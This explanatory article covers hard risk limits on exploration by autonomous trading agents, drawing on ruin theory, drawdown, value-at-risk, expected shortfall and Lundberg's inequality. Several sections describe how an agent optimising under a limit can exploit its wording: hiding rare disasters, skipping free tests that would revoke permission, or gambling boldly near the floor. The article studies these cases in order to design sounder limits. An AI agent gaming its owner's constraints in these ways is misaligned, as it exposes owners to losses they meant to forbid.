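# Hard risk limits on exploration by autonomous trading and allocation agents with heavy-tailed losses

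## What is being limited and why the size of the worst losses matters

A risk limit on exploration caps how much money an autonomous trading or allocation agent may lose while it finds out which strategies work. The agent is a program that decides what to buy, sell or fund, within instructions a person gave it in advance. Actuaries have studied since 1903 how much capital an insurer needs to keep claims from exhausting it, and portfolio managers often work under limits on how far an account may fall from its peak. Much of the older work on these closely related problems carries over to a learning agent, but some of the best-known results hold only if very large losses are extremely rare, and in trading they often are not.

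Brokers opened retail accounts to trading agents in 2026. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that Robinhood let customers connect their own agents in May and offered ready-made ones to all of its roughly 29 million customers in September. Interactive Brokers lets eligible clients authorise a connected AI to submit orders from a separately funded part of the account without the client approving each one.

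### Why exploration costs money

The usual model of learning by trying is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. An agent faces several options, or arms, each of which pays out at random from a distribution the agent does not know. In every round the agent picks one arm and sees only what that arm pays. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial. A doctor who gives a patient the medicine that seems the weaker of two learns something about it, but the patient may go uncured. This is exploration, which means picking an arm partly to learn about it, as opposed to exploitation, which means picking the arm that looks best so far.

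In the textbook bandit problem, a bad start does no lasting harm because the agent can sample freely in the early rounds and earn back its losses later. Riou and colleagues instead give the agent a budget B. Each round, the agent picks one of several securities and adds the payoff to its budget. It must stop for good once nothing is left, so early mistakes can end the process. If every payoff is +1 or −1 and every security sometimes loses, no strategy can remove this risk entirely, because B straight losses can happen whichever securities the agent picks. With a budget of 5 and securities that each lose 45% of the time, the agent has about a 1.8% chance of losing its whole budget in the first five rounds.

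Markets are easier than the bandit model in one respect. Prices are public, so an agent can work out what an untried strategy would have earned last year, or run it on a simulated account. Both methods cost nothing, but they assume that the agent's orders would have gone through at the recorded prices and that the future will resemble the record. The second assumption is weakest for the largest losses, which matter most. Suppose a strategy has a one in a thousand chance of a disastrous loss each day, independently of other days. A record of 250 trading days then has a 78% chance of containing no such loss, in which case the strategy will look safe. To learn more, the agent must wait for more data or put money at risk.

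### Ruin, drawdown and the loss budget

Suppose an agent has capital of 100 and can put money into any of four untried strategies, A, B, C and D, or hold cash. Its owner sets a floor of 80. If the account falls to 80 or below, the agent must close its positions and stop. The loss budget, the amount the agent may lose before it must stop, is therefore 20. The owner does not know any strategy's average profit or how bad its worst days can be.

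Ruin means exhausting the loss budget. The word is a little dramatic here, since the account may still hold 80, but for the agent the game is over. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the profits (positive) or losses (negative) of successive rounds, the time of ruin is the first round t at which

20 + X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₜ ≤ 0,

and it is infinite if that never happens. The ruin probability is the chance that the time of ruin is finite, or, for an owner who cares about a set period, the chance that it comes before a given date.

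Insurance mathematicians ask the same question about insurers. In their basic model, the Cramér–Lundberg model, an insurer starts with some capital, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims of random size at random times. They study how the ruin probability falls as the starting capital grows. For the trading agent, the loss budget replaces the insurer's capital and trading losses replace the claims. Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, show why such risks shouldn't be judged by their average. Bunching some claims into single large ones, as a hailstorm does with car damage, always makes ruin more likely, even when the expected total stays the same. Depending on how the claims bunch, the ruin probability can fall arbitrarily slowly as capital increases.

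Drawdown is the fall in account value from its highest level so far, rather than from its starting value, as a share of that highest level. If the agent's account rises from 100 to 125 and then returns to 100, the agent has used none of its loss budget but has had a drawdown of 20%. A 20% drawdown limit therefore sets a floor that rises whenever the account reaches a new high. The floor starts at 80, the same as the fixed one, and is 100 once the account has reached 125.

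The same trading record can look very different under the two measures. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes an agent that a software engineer, Jake Nesler, built on Anthropic's Claude model and ran with $100,000 of simulated money. After some tuning, it gained about 7% in 30 days, against roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500. It also had drawdowns of up to 22% during that period, so a 20% drawdown limit would have stopped it within the month.

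### Three strengths of "hard"

A hard constraint is a limit that no expected gain can offset. The alternative is a penalty, which the agent weighs against profit. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe how engineers soften a constraint by permitting violations and adding a charge to the objective that grows with the size of the violation. Suppose the owner charges the agent 3 for every unit by which the account ends below 80. The agent will then accept any gamble whose expected profit is more than three times the expected shortfall. Schoellig and colleagues also note that in convex problems a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as the hard constraint, provided that some plan satisfies the constraint. But the penalty needed depends on how much the agent could gain by breaking the limit, which nobody knows before exploration.

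Ruling out such trades still leaves open what must hold. Let M be the largest loss, measured from the starting 100, that the account ever shows. Hitting 80 exactly is ruin but keeps within the limit; anything lower breaks it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the main ways of writing a limit for an agent that learns from rewards. For the account with a loss budget of 20 they come down to these:

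| Limit | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Every-path limit | M ≤ 20 with probability 1 |
| Probability limit | M > 20 with probability at most, say, 1% |
| Average limit | the expected value of M is at most 20 |

An every-path limit is what most people have in mind when they hear "hard". Control engineers usually obtain it by assuming that every disturbance lies in some known, bounded set, and then planning for the worst one in the set. The guarantee is only as good as that assumption. (Strictly, "with probability 1" allows exceptions that have no chance of occurring, which makes no practical difference here.)

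A probability limit needs a time span as well as a percentage. Wachi and colleagues describe a joint chance constraint, in which one probability covers the entire run. This is far stricter than applying the same percentage to each day. If an agent has a 1% chance of a breach on each of 250 independent days, its chance of at least one breach over the year is about 92%. Value-at-risk, the loss exceeded with a stated small probability, also needs a stated period.

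A limit on the average is the weakest kind, but it is one of the most popular among researchers because it has the same mathematical form as the expected reward and so fits existing algorithms. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the weakness. An agent can keep going left, earning one unit of reward and taking one unit of damage each time, or go right and finish. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run ends with damage of exactly 5. If only the average damage is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average reward is the same, but a short calculation shows that damage exceeds 5 in about a third of runs and reaches 15 or more in about 6%. A limit on the average over many runs therefore gives little protection to an owner who has one account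 and cannot start again.

A limit on an average can be stronger than this, depending on what the owner averages. Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is no greater than the expected number of steps spent there. An agent that is expected to spend at most 0.01 days below the floor therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going below it.

The meaning of "hard" varies between fields. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) reserves the word for constraints that are guaranteed to hold, and ranks probabilistic and soft constraints below them. In finance, a firm may call a 1% ruin probability a hard limit, meaning that traders may not negotiate it. Both uses are reasonable, so readers need to check which one a writer means.

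### Light and heavy tails

How much an agent gives up under any of these limits depends on the tail of its losses, meaning how quickly the probability of a loss larger than x shrinks as x grows. For an exponential loss with mean 1, that probability is e⁻ˣ. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution, however slowly the exponential decays. All other distributions, including the exponential and the normal, are light-tailed.

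The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, for which the chance of a loss above x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss. The power α is called the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 3, doubling the size of the loss divides its probability by eight, however large the loss already is. If m = 2/3 and the index is 3, the Pareto loss also has a mean of 1, so the two distributions can be compared directly.

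| Chance of a loss above | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, mean 1, tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 27 |
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 422 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 27,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 235 quadrillion | 1 in 216,000 |

A single loss that exceeds the whole budget of 20 is about 18,000 times more likely under the Pareto distribution, even though the Pareto looks safer for losses up to 5 and has a smaller standard deviation, about 0.58 against 1. An agent that compared the average and volatility of two strategies with these losses over a few hundred observations would probably prefer the Pareto one.

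Many classical bounds in ruin theory and machine learning also do not apply to heavy-tailed losses, because they assume that the loss's moment generating function is finite for some positive s. For a loss X, this function is the expected value of e^(sX), and Nair and colleagues prove that a loss is heavy-tailed exactly when the function is infinite for every positive s.

Most heavy-tailed distributions that people use in practice belong to a class with a further property. A distribution is subexponential if, for n independent losses and a large total t,

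P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > t) ≈ n · P(X₁ > t),

with the ratio of the two sides tending to 1 as t grows. The right-hand side is roughly the chance that some single loss exceeds t by itself, so a very large total is usually due to one very large loss. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, explains this with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to an unusually large figure, many of them are probably a bit tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one of them is probably a celebrity. For a trading agent the difference is practical. Light-tailed losses tend to eat up the budget in a series of bad rounds, which gives a monitor time to react. A subexponential loss can take the account from 95 to 60 in one step, and a rule that says "stop at 80" comes into play only afterwards.

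The meanings of "heavy-tailed" and "sub-exponential" vary across the literature. Some writers use "heavy-tailed" only for distributions with infinite variance, which excludes the Pareto loss in the table. In much of statistics and machine learning, "sub-exponential" means nearly the opposite of what it means here, a tail that falls at least as fast as an exponential.

### Four kinds of loss that are easy to confuse

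**Bounded losses** have a largest possible value. For example, someone who buys shares with their own money can lose at most what they paid. Riou and colleagues assume losses of at most 1 per round. An agent that stops trading once its account is below 81 can then never end below 80, so an every-path limit is achievable. But the bound has to be small compared with the budget. A guarantee that a position cannot lose more than 1,000 is of little use to an agent that is allowed to lose only 20, unless the agent can shrink the position.

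**Unbounded but light-tailed losses** have no largest value, but very large ones are extremely rare. Normally distributed daily returns, for example, imply losses of this type. An every-path limit cannot hold while the agent has any such position open, but a probability limit can, often with a modest budget, because the chance that a single loss exceeds the budget falls at least exponentially as the budget grows.

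**Heavy-tailed losses with a finite mean** are the usual case for financial assets. A Pareto loss has a finite mean if its tail index is above 1 and a finite variance if it is above 2. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports that asset returns typically have a finite mean but an infinite fourth or fifth moment (the average of the fourth or fifth power). A strategy's average profit is then still meaningful, and an agent can estimate it with enough data. However, with a tail index of 3, an owner who wants a single budget-breaking loss to be a thousand times less likely needs a budget ten times as large.

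**Losses with an infinite mean** arise at a tail index of 1 or below. No limit on the average loss can hold for them, and a longer record does not help, because the sample average never converges. Chen and Wang cite an analysis of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems, in which six of eight business lines had an estimated tail index below 1. Estimates for losses from cyber risk lie between 0.6 and 0.7. An agent that trades through software is exposed to both operational and cyber losses, whatever the tail index of the assets it holds.

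There is only so much money in the world, so every loss has a ceiling and every mean is finite. Chen and Wang accept this premise, but they argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that imposing a ceiling can give varying or misleading answers. For a Pareto loss with a tail index of 1 and a smallest value of 1, the average is about 7.9 if the ceiling is 1,000 and about 14.8 if it is a million. The average therefore depends on a ceiling that the owner has to guess. Past losses cannot settle whether the underlying mean is finite, because any finite record has a finite average, whatever process produced it.

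## Stating the limit and seeing what it makes the agent want

An owner who wants to keep an account of 100 from falling below 80 still has to decide exactly what the agent must avoid, and with what probability. The agent will look for the most profitable behaviour the limit's wording allows, and some widely used wordings allow behaviour the owner would hate.

### Four choices

The floor can stay at 80 or rise with the account's peak. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) limits the chance that wealth ever falls below a set share of its starting value, and calls such a fall a drawdown. *On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) measures drawdown from the running peak, as is usual in finance. A fixed floor protects the original capital but lets the agent gamble with its winnings. A rising floor also protects the winnings, but it may stop an agent that is well ahead overall.

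The limit can have a finite or infinite horizon. A one-year limit doesn't cover later years, and a 0.5% chance of a breach each year grows to 9.5% over twenty independent years. An owner may therefore prefer to limit the chance of ever reaching the floor. This is often feasible with a fixed floor and a strategy that makes money on average, because the account tends to grow away from the floor. But if the floor rises to stay 20% below the account's peak, an agent that always stakes the same share of its account on a strategy that sometimes loses will eventually hit it. To avoid this, the agent has to cut its positions as the account nears the floor.

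A finite limit can apply throughout the period or only at the end. For an account that moves in small steps with no trend, the chance of touching the floor during the year is about twice the chance of ending the year below it. Ruin probability covers the whole period, while value-at-risk usually covers only the end.

Next come the permitted probability and the question of whether the size of a breach counts. For a loss L and a confidence level c, such as 99%, value-at-risk is the smallest x for which

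P(L > x) ≤ 1 − c.

Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond the value-at-risk x, E[L | L > x], at least when the loss has a continuous distribution. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* defines both measures essentially this way. Value-at-risk depends only on how often losses exceed x, while expected shortfall also depends on how far they exceed it. If losses have an infinite mean, expected shortfall is infinite at every confidence level.

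Regulators use different risk measures. Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, uses value-at-risk. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* gives the level as 99.5% over one year, so the capital should be enough in all but one year in 200. The Basel Committee, whose standards for banks take effect through national rules, has moved to expected shortfall for market risk. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank that models its own risk must use the 97.5% level. The bank starts from a ten-day horizon, extends it to as much as 120 days for positions that are slow to sell, and calibrates the result to the worst 12 months in a record going back to at least 2007. For normally distributed losses, a 97.5% expected shortfall nearly equals a 99% value-at-risk.

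Neither level tells an owner much about losses that could use up the whole budget. Take the exponential and Pareto losses with mean 1 from the previous section:

| Confidence level | Value-at-risk, exponential | Value-at-risk, Pareto | Expected shortfall, exponential | Expected shortfall, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 99.5% | 5.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 10.0 |

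The Pareto strategy is safer by both the insurers' and the banks' measures, although it is far more likely to use up the whole budget in one go. Expected shortfall reverses the ranking only at a more extreme level, such as 99.9%, which is very hard to check against experience. An earlier version of the Basel Committee's chapter, which requires a 99.9% one-year value-at-risk for the risk that borrowers default, states that robust direct validation by standard backtesting will not be possible.

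### Why a probability limit does not fit expected-utility theory

Economists usually model a rational agent as assigning a utility to every outcome and choosing the option with the highest average utility. A hard limit on probability does not fit this model. Suppose the agent may accept at most a 1% chance of a breach. Strategy X earns 6 on average and breaches 1.5% of the time, while strategy Y earns 2 and never breaches. The agent must choose Y because X exceeds the limit.

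Now suppose the agent has to commit itself before a coin toss, and will trade only if the coin lands heads. Choosing X now carries a 0.75% chance of a breach, which is within the limit, so the agent switches to X. An expected-utility maximiser that preferred Y to X would still prefer Y, because the coin toss halves the chance of trading under either option. Decision theorists call this property independence, and the limit violates it.

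A fixed penalty for each breach would restore independence, but the limit would then no longer be hard.

The case for a limit nevertheless has a long history. The economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 that investors should put safety first and make the chance of a disaster as small as possible. His investor knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the final account value. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of ending at or below a disaster level d is at most

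σ² / (μ − d)²,

so the investor picks the portfolio with the largest (μ − d)/σ. With d = 80, a strategy with a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 10 has a bound of 16%. One with a mean of 103 and a standard deviation of 5 has a bound of 4.7%, and Roy's investor takes it. The inequality assumes no particular distribution, but it does need a finite variance, which a loss with a tail index of 2 or below lacks. In 1956 Lester Telser gave the rule the form that most risk limits have now: maximise the expected return while keeping the chance of disaster below a set figure.

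Two further arguments apply especially to an agent that is still learning. First, an agent that loses its whole budget can't continue, so it also loses everything it would have earned later. Second, its profit estimates are least accurate while it is exploring. If a high expected gain can justify a higher chance of ruin, the agent can end up accepting that risk because it has overestimated the gain.

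A defender of expected utility can reply that the first of these costs belongs in the utility function. If an agent that survives would earn another 30, then ruin costs 30 on top of the loss itself. This is right in principle, but nobody knows that figure until the agent has explored.

Critics also object that a pure probability limit treats all breaches alike and rules out any plan just over the limit. Ending at 79 is as bad as ending at zero, and a plan with a 1.01% chance of a breach is unacceptable even if it is otherwise much better than one with a 0.99% chance. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared these limits, which operations researchers call chance constraints, with models that put a cost on dealing with a breach. They judged chance constraints "seriously deficient" for modelling practical decisions. That seems too strong when the owner cannot put a cost on a breach. But the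 objection matters more when the agent optimises hard against the limit, because it will then exploit whatever the limit leaves out.

### Larger losses in the worst states

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor maximises expected utility under a value-at-risk limit. In their model the investor can buy or sell a payoff in any future state of the market, and a payoff in a bad state costs more relative to its probability than one in a good state.

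A three-state version shows the mechanism. The agent starts with 100, interest rates are zero, and the agent maximises the average logarithm of its final wealth. The last three columns show its final wealth with no limit, with at most a 1% chance of ending below 80, and with a cap of 0.4 on today's cost of insuring the remaining shortfall below 80.

| State | Probability | Price today of 1 paid in that state | No limit | 1% probability limit | Cap on cost of shortfall |
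|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.85 | 105.9 | 104.3 | 104.0 |
| Poor | 9% | 0.13 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Terrible | 1% | 0.02 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 60.0 |

The probability limit makes the agent raise its wealth in the poor state to 80. To do this, it accepts less wealth in the other two states, including the terrible one, which the 1% allowance lets it leave uninsured. So the limit cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to 1% but makes the worst outcome slightly worse.

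The increase is small in Basak and Shapiro's own calculations too. Losses in the worst states were 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. But they were often two to ten times as large under the value-at-risk limit as under a cap like the one in the last column, depending on how tight the cap was and how much risk the investor would tolerate. In the three-state example, moving to the cap leaves the agent about 0.3 worse off in the good state and almost 11 better off in the terrible one.

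Basak and Shapiro assume that prices move continuously and that the investor can trade against every risk. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden jumps and found that they push the investor towards insuring the floor in every state, which makes the problem less severe. A learning agent doesn't know the prices of future states, but it could arrive by trial and error at a position similar to the one in Basak and Shapiro's model. A strategy that collects small premiums for insuring others against a crash will earn steady profits and pass a 1% limit if the crash is rare enough, so a search for profitable strategies under the limit will tend to find such strategies.

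### When a free test lowers expected profit

Exploration is worthwhile because the information it yields helps the agent choose. In standard decision theory, free information never has negative value. As *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains, an agent that can ignore what it learns cannot be worse off for having learned it. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which a chance constraint breaks this rule. In that example, sample information had negative value, and perfect information had an even lower value.

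The same thing can happen to the agent with four untried strategies. Suppose strategy A has a 90% chance of being ordinary and a 10% chance of being risky. If it is ordinary, it earns 2 on average after losses and has a 0.5% chance of breaching the floor. If it is risky, it earns 10 on average after losses and has a 4% chance of a breach. The only alternative is cash, which earns nothing, and the limit is a 1% chance of a breach.

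Without a test, the chance of a breach is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%, so the agent may trade and expects to earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. Now suppose a free test shows which kind of strategy A is, and the owner applies the limit again after the result. If A turns out to be risky, its 4% chance of a breach rules it out and the agent must hold cash. The agent's expected profit before the test is therefore only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the perfect test has a value of −1.

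A less accurate test reduces expected profit by less. If it flags 80% of risky strategies and 5% of ordinary ones, the agent can trade whenever there is no flag and expects to earn 1.91. This test's value is about −0.89, which gives the same ordering as Blau's. An agent that maximised profit under this limit would expect to earn more if it skipped both tests.

Part of this loss arises because the agent's objective gives no credit for being further inside the limit. The perfect test lowers the overall chance of a breach from 0.85% to 0.45%, which the owner may well think worth 1, but the objective ignores this. The rest of the loss depends on when the limit applies. If the 1% covers the whole plan, drawn up before the test, the agent can plan to trade whatever the result, and the test can no longer make it worse off. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes trade a strategy that it knows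 has a 4% chance of a breach, because other possible results would have been safer. Few owners would be happy to see it do so after bad news. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) discusses this kind of policy, in which the agent chooses a plan at the start and never revises it, and points out that the usual step-by-step methods for finding the best plan no longer work.

Researchers argued about Blau's example for more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper (1975) disputed that there was a dilemma. Jagannathan later restated the problem with a utility function, and the value of information then behaved normally. LaValle (1987) replied that the restated problem was not equivalent to the original, so it did not refute Blau. Jagannathan answered that LaValle's criticism rested on a mistaken result. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)* used a numerical example to show how hard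 it is to explain the value of information within a chance constraint. LaValle's point seems right for a hard limit, because a utility function that lets gains offset breaches replaces the owner's limit with a different one.

For exploration, a practical solution is to make untested strategies fail the limit. Suppose the owner assumes a 20% chance that A is risky, instead of 10%. The estimated chance of a breach is now 1.2%, so the agent is not allowed to trade A without testing it. The test then raises the agent's expected profit from 0 to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A cautious starting assumption gives the agent a reason to test, because a good result lets it trade, whereas under an optimistic assumption a test can only take away permission it already has.

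### An agent whose own losses are capped

So far the agent has cared about large losses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, consider traders who care very little about them, for example because the worst they personally face is losing their job. Such a trader's disutility from a very large loss grows no faster than some power of the loss with exponent below 1, such as its square root. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in many standard market models, limits on value-at-risk or expected shortfall do not reduce the utility that such a trader can reach.

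The proof uses a bet with two outcomes. Suppose the limit says that the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases must not exceed 20. The agent takes a bet that gains 10 with probability 99.99% and loses 7,490 in a disaster with probability 0.01%. The worst 2.5% of cases then include the 0.01% in which the disaster happens and 2.49% in which the agent gains 10. The average loss across them is exactly 20, so the bet meets the limit. The agent pays for the gain by selling insurance against the disaster. If the price of that insurance, relative to the disaster's probability, rises without bound as the disaster gets rarer, the agent can finance any gain it likes by choosing a rare enough disaster.

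How far this applies in practice depends on those prices. The agent in the example needs buyers who will pay about 13 times the insurance's average payout. The Black–Scholes model, the textbook model of option prices, gives a price of only about 4.5 times the average payout, assuming a one-year horizon and the reward for risk that Basak and Shapiro use. Under those assumptions, the agent could finance a gain of 10 only by insuring against an event with less than a one-in-ten-billion chance, and if the event happened it would lose more than seven billion on an account of 100. No broker would allow a bet that could lose so much. Smaller bets of the same kind are more realistic, particularly as insurance against market crashes often costs more than the Black–Scholes model implies. Margin rules and position limits probably do more to stop such bets than the expected-shortfall limit.

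*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) takes as its worst case a trader with limited liability who cares only about average profit. A designer can easily create such a trader by accident. If a training run ends when the account reaches the floor, and the agent gets the same score whether the account ends at 79 or at minus 1,000, the agent's losses are capped even though the owner's are not. The score should include the full loss.

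Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting the average of a quantity that grows faster than the loss, such as its square. A loss of 20 in 2.5% of cases then contributes 0.025 × 400 = 10 to the average. The disaster in the example contributes 0.0001 × 7,490², or about 5,600, and rarer disasters of the same kind contribute still more. They show that such limits restrain traders with capped losses in reasonable markets, including the Black–Scholes model. But if a strategy's losses have infinite variance, the average squared loss is also infinite, so the limit excludes the strategy at any size.

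### Risk-taking near the floor

An agent that has used up most of its budget may have good reason to raise its stakes. Suppose the account has fallen to 85, the floor is 80, and the agent's only aim is to get back to 100 before it hits the floor. It can stake any amount on bets that pay even money. It might stake everything it can afford to lose, first 5 and then, if it wins, 10, or it might bet 1 at a time.

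| Chance of winning each bet | Success with stakes of 5, then 10 | Success with stakes of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | 30% | 65% |

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that when the odds are against a gambler, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching a target than staking as much as possible at each step, up to the amount needed to reach it. They called this bold play. Small stakes do worse because they expose the gambler to the unfavourable odds for more rounds. When the odds are favourable, an agent with plenty of time should bet small instead. A deadline can restore the incentive to gamble. Basak and Shapiro cite a case in which the best way to maximise the chance of reaching a target by a fixed date is to buy a binary option, which pays a set amount or nothing.

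A value-at-risk limit can produce the same behaviour without an explicit target. In Basak and Shapiro's model, when a falling market makes it uncertain whether the investor will end above the floor, the investor buys more shares than it would without the limit. If the market recovers, the investor ends at or above the floor; otherwise, it bears the losses in the worst states, which it had already left uninsured. The model predicts that share prices are more volatile in falling markets when many investors have such limits.

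### Repairing the limit

One reply is to apply the limit repeatedly instead of once. Armstrong and Brigo cite research in which value-at-risk limits work better when the investor recalculates them as new information arrives. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) stresses that the results about traders with capped losses concern static limits, set once on the final value, and that dynamic limits change the situation greatly. But Basak and Shapiro report that the investor's policy keeps the same structure when a value-at-risk limit applies repeatedly over time. The findings probably differ because some repeated limits leave the agent more freedom between checks than others. An agent that only has to pass at the end of each month can still build an all-or-nothing bet within the month, but it has much less room to do so if the limit caps the size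 of its position at every moment.

An agent whose limit is recalculated after every piece of news is in the same position as the agent with the free test, and may profit from avoiding information. Owners who recalculate often should therefore make the tests compulsory, or start from assumptions so cautious that the agent gets the money only if the tests go well.

A second reply is to penalize the breach, as Hogan and colleagues preferred. A penalty alone gives up the hard limit, but an owner can keep a hard cap on the chance of going below 80 and also penalize the agent for each unit below it. The penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer 79 to 30, which the cap alone does not.

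An owner who would rather not choose a price can set a series of floors and allow a smaller probability of falling below each lower one. Busseti and colleagues found a single condition that does this. Let R be the factor by which a round of trading multiplies the account, so that R = 0.9 after a 10% loss, and assume that each round's R is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the average of R^(−λ) is at most 1 for some positive number λ, then the chance that the account ever falls below a fraction a of its starting value is less than a^λ, for every a between 0 and 1.

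A floor of 80 with a 1% chance of ever falling below it requires λ = ln 0.01 / ln 0.8, or about 20.6. The same condition limits the chance of falling below 70 to about 0.06%, and the chance of losing half the account to less than one in a million. Because deeper losses are limited more tightly, the agent gains nothing by concentrating its losses in a few terrible cases. The condition is hard to check because, in the average of R^(−20.6), a round that loses 20% of the account counts 100 times as much as a round that breaks even, and a round that loses half counts about 1.6 million times as much. Whether an untried strategy meets the condition may therefore depend mostly on losses that the agent has never seen.

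## Computing the capital needed when losses are light-tailed

Suppose the owner wants at most a 1% chance that the agent ever uses up its budget of 20. If losses are light-tailed, the owner can check this with a few lines of algebra, because the ruin probability falls exponentially as the budget grows, at a rate set by the adjustment coefficient. But the calculation needs the strategy's average profit, which an agent that has picked its strategy from many candidates will usually overestimate.

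### The insurer's model

Martin-Löf and Sköllermo (2011), in *Notes on risk theory*, trace the Cramér–Lundberg model to work by Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér in the early twentieth century. Write b for the insurer's starting capital and c for its steady premium rate. The model assumes that claims arrive independently of one another and at a constant average rate, and that their sizes Y₁, Y₂ and so on are independent draws from one distribution. If N claims have arrived by time t, the insurer has

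b + ct − (Y₁ + … + Y_N).

We measure time so that one claim arrives per unit on average. The premium rate c must then exceed the average claim E[Y], because otherwise ruin is certain, however large b is. The safety loading θ is this excess as a fraction of E[Y], so c = (1 + θ)E[Y].

For a trading agent, b is the loss budget and the premiums are what the agent earns between losing trades. Traders call total gains divided by total losses the profit factor, so a profit factor of 1.2 corresponds to a safety loading of 20%.

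The adjustment coefficient is the positive number r that solves

E[e^(rY)] = 1 + cr.

The equation is simpler in terms of profit. Let X be the net profit of one round, which here means the income since the last loss minus the next loss. The same r then solves

E[e^(−rX)] = 1.

*On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk* (Meilijson, 2008) starts from this second form, which works for any series of independent trades with the same distribution, whether or not they resemble insurance.

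The value r = 0 also solves the equation. As r rises from zero, the average of e^(−rX) first falls, because the mean profit is positive, and later rises, because losses weigh increasingly heavily in it. It therefore returns to 1 at one positive value of r, the adjustment coefficient. For a few light-tailed distributions, the average jumps to infinity before it gets back to 1. *Classification of the Bounds on the Probability of Ruin for Lévy Processes* (Spielmann, 2017) shows that an exponential bound still holds, with the jump point in place of the adjustment coefficient. For heavy-tailed losses, the average is infinite at every positive r, so there is no adjustment coefficient.

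### Lundberg's inequality

Lundberg's inequality states that the probability of ever being ruined is at most e^(−rb). The proof uses a danger score, which after each round equals e^(−r × remaining budget). The score starts at e^(−rb) and reaches 1 when the budget is gone.

1. A round with profit X multiplies the score by e^(−rX), which averages 1 by the choice of r. Whatever has happened so far, the expected score after the next round therefore equals the present score. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, and it behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.
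2. Let the agent stop at ruin or after n rounds, whichever comes first. No stopping rule of this kind can change the average result of a fair game, so the expected score at the stop is still e^(−rb).
3. If the agent stops because of ruin, the remaining budget is zero or less and the score is at least 1. Otherwise, the score is some positive number. The expected score is therefore at least as large as the probability of ruin within n rounds.
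4. So the probability of ruin within n rounds is at most e^(−rb). This holds for every n, and therefore also for an agent that trades for ever.

In *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance*, Pham (2008) proves the inequality another way, by reweighting the probabilities so that ruin becomes certain. The reweighted model also approximates the most likely route to ruin. For exponential losses with mean 1 and a safety loading of 20%, the reweighting makes losses 20% larger and 20% more frequent. At that rate, the agent takes about 100 losses to use up a budget of 20, so a monitor usually has time to react.

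### How much capital

For exponential losses with mean 1, E[e^(rY)] = 1/(1 − r). With a safety loading of 20%, c is 1.2, and the equation gives r = 1/6. Lundberg's inequality then caps the ruin probability for a budget of 20 at e^(−20/6), or 3.6%.

The true figure is a little lower, because the final loss usually takes the account through the floor and the score ends above 1. Spielmann gives the exact relation: the ruin probability is e^(−rb) divided by the average of e^(r × overshoot) over the cases that end in ruin, where the overshoot is the distance below the floor. An exponential loss that exceeds the remaining budget exceeds it by an amount that is again exponential with mean 1, however much budget remained. The average is then 1.2, and the ruin probability is

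(1/1.2) e^(−b/6).

Martin-Löf and Sköllermo derive the same formula by counting how often the account reaches a new low. A budget of 20 gives a ruin probability of about 3%, so it fails the owner's 1% test. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on the safety loading.

| Safety loading | Ruin probability with a budget of 20 | Budget for 1% | Budget for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 96 | 144 |
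| 10% | 15% | 50 | 75 |
| 20% | 3.0% | 26.5 | 40 |
| 50% | 0.08% | 13 | 20 |

The calculation is easier to remember in terms of 1/r, which is an amount of money and equals 6 in the example. Meilijson notes that Aumann and Serrano arrived at the same quantity as an index of a gamble's riskiness. By Lundberg's inequality, a budget of 4.6 times 1/r is always enough for a 1% limit, and 6.9 times 1/r is enough for a 0.1% limit.

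A larger budget makes a breach less likely but does not reduce its average depth. With exponential losses, a ruined agent ends on average 1 below the floor, whether its budget was 5 or 50.

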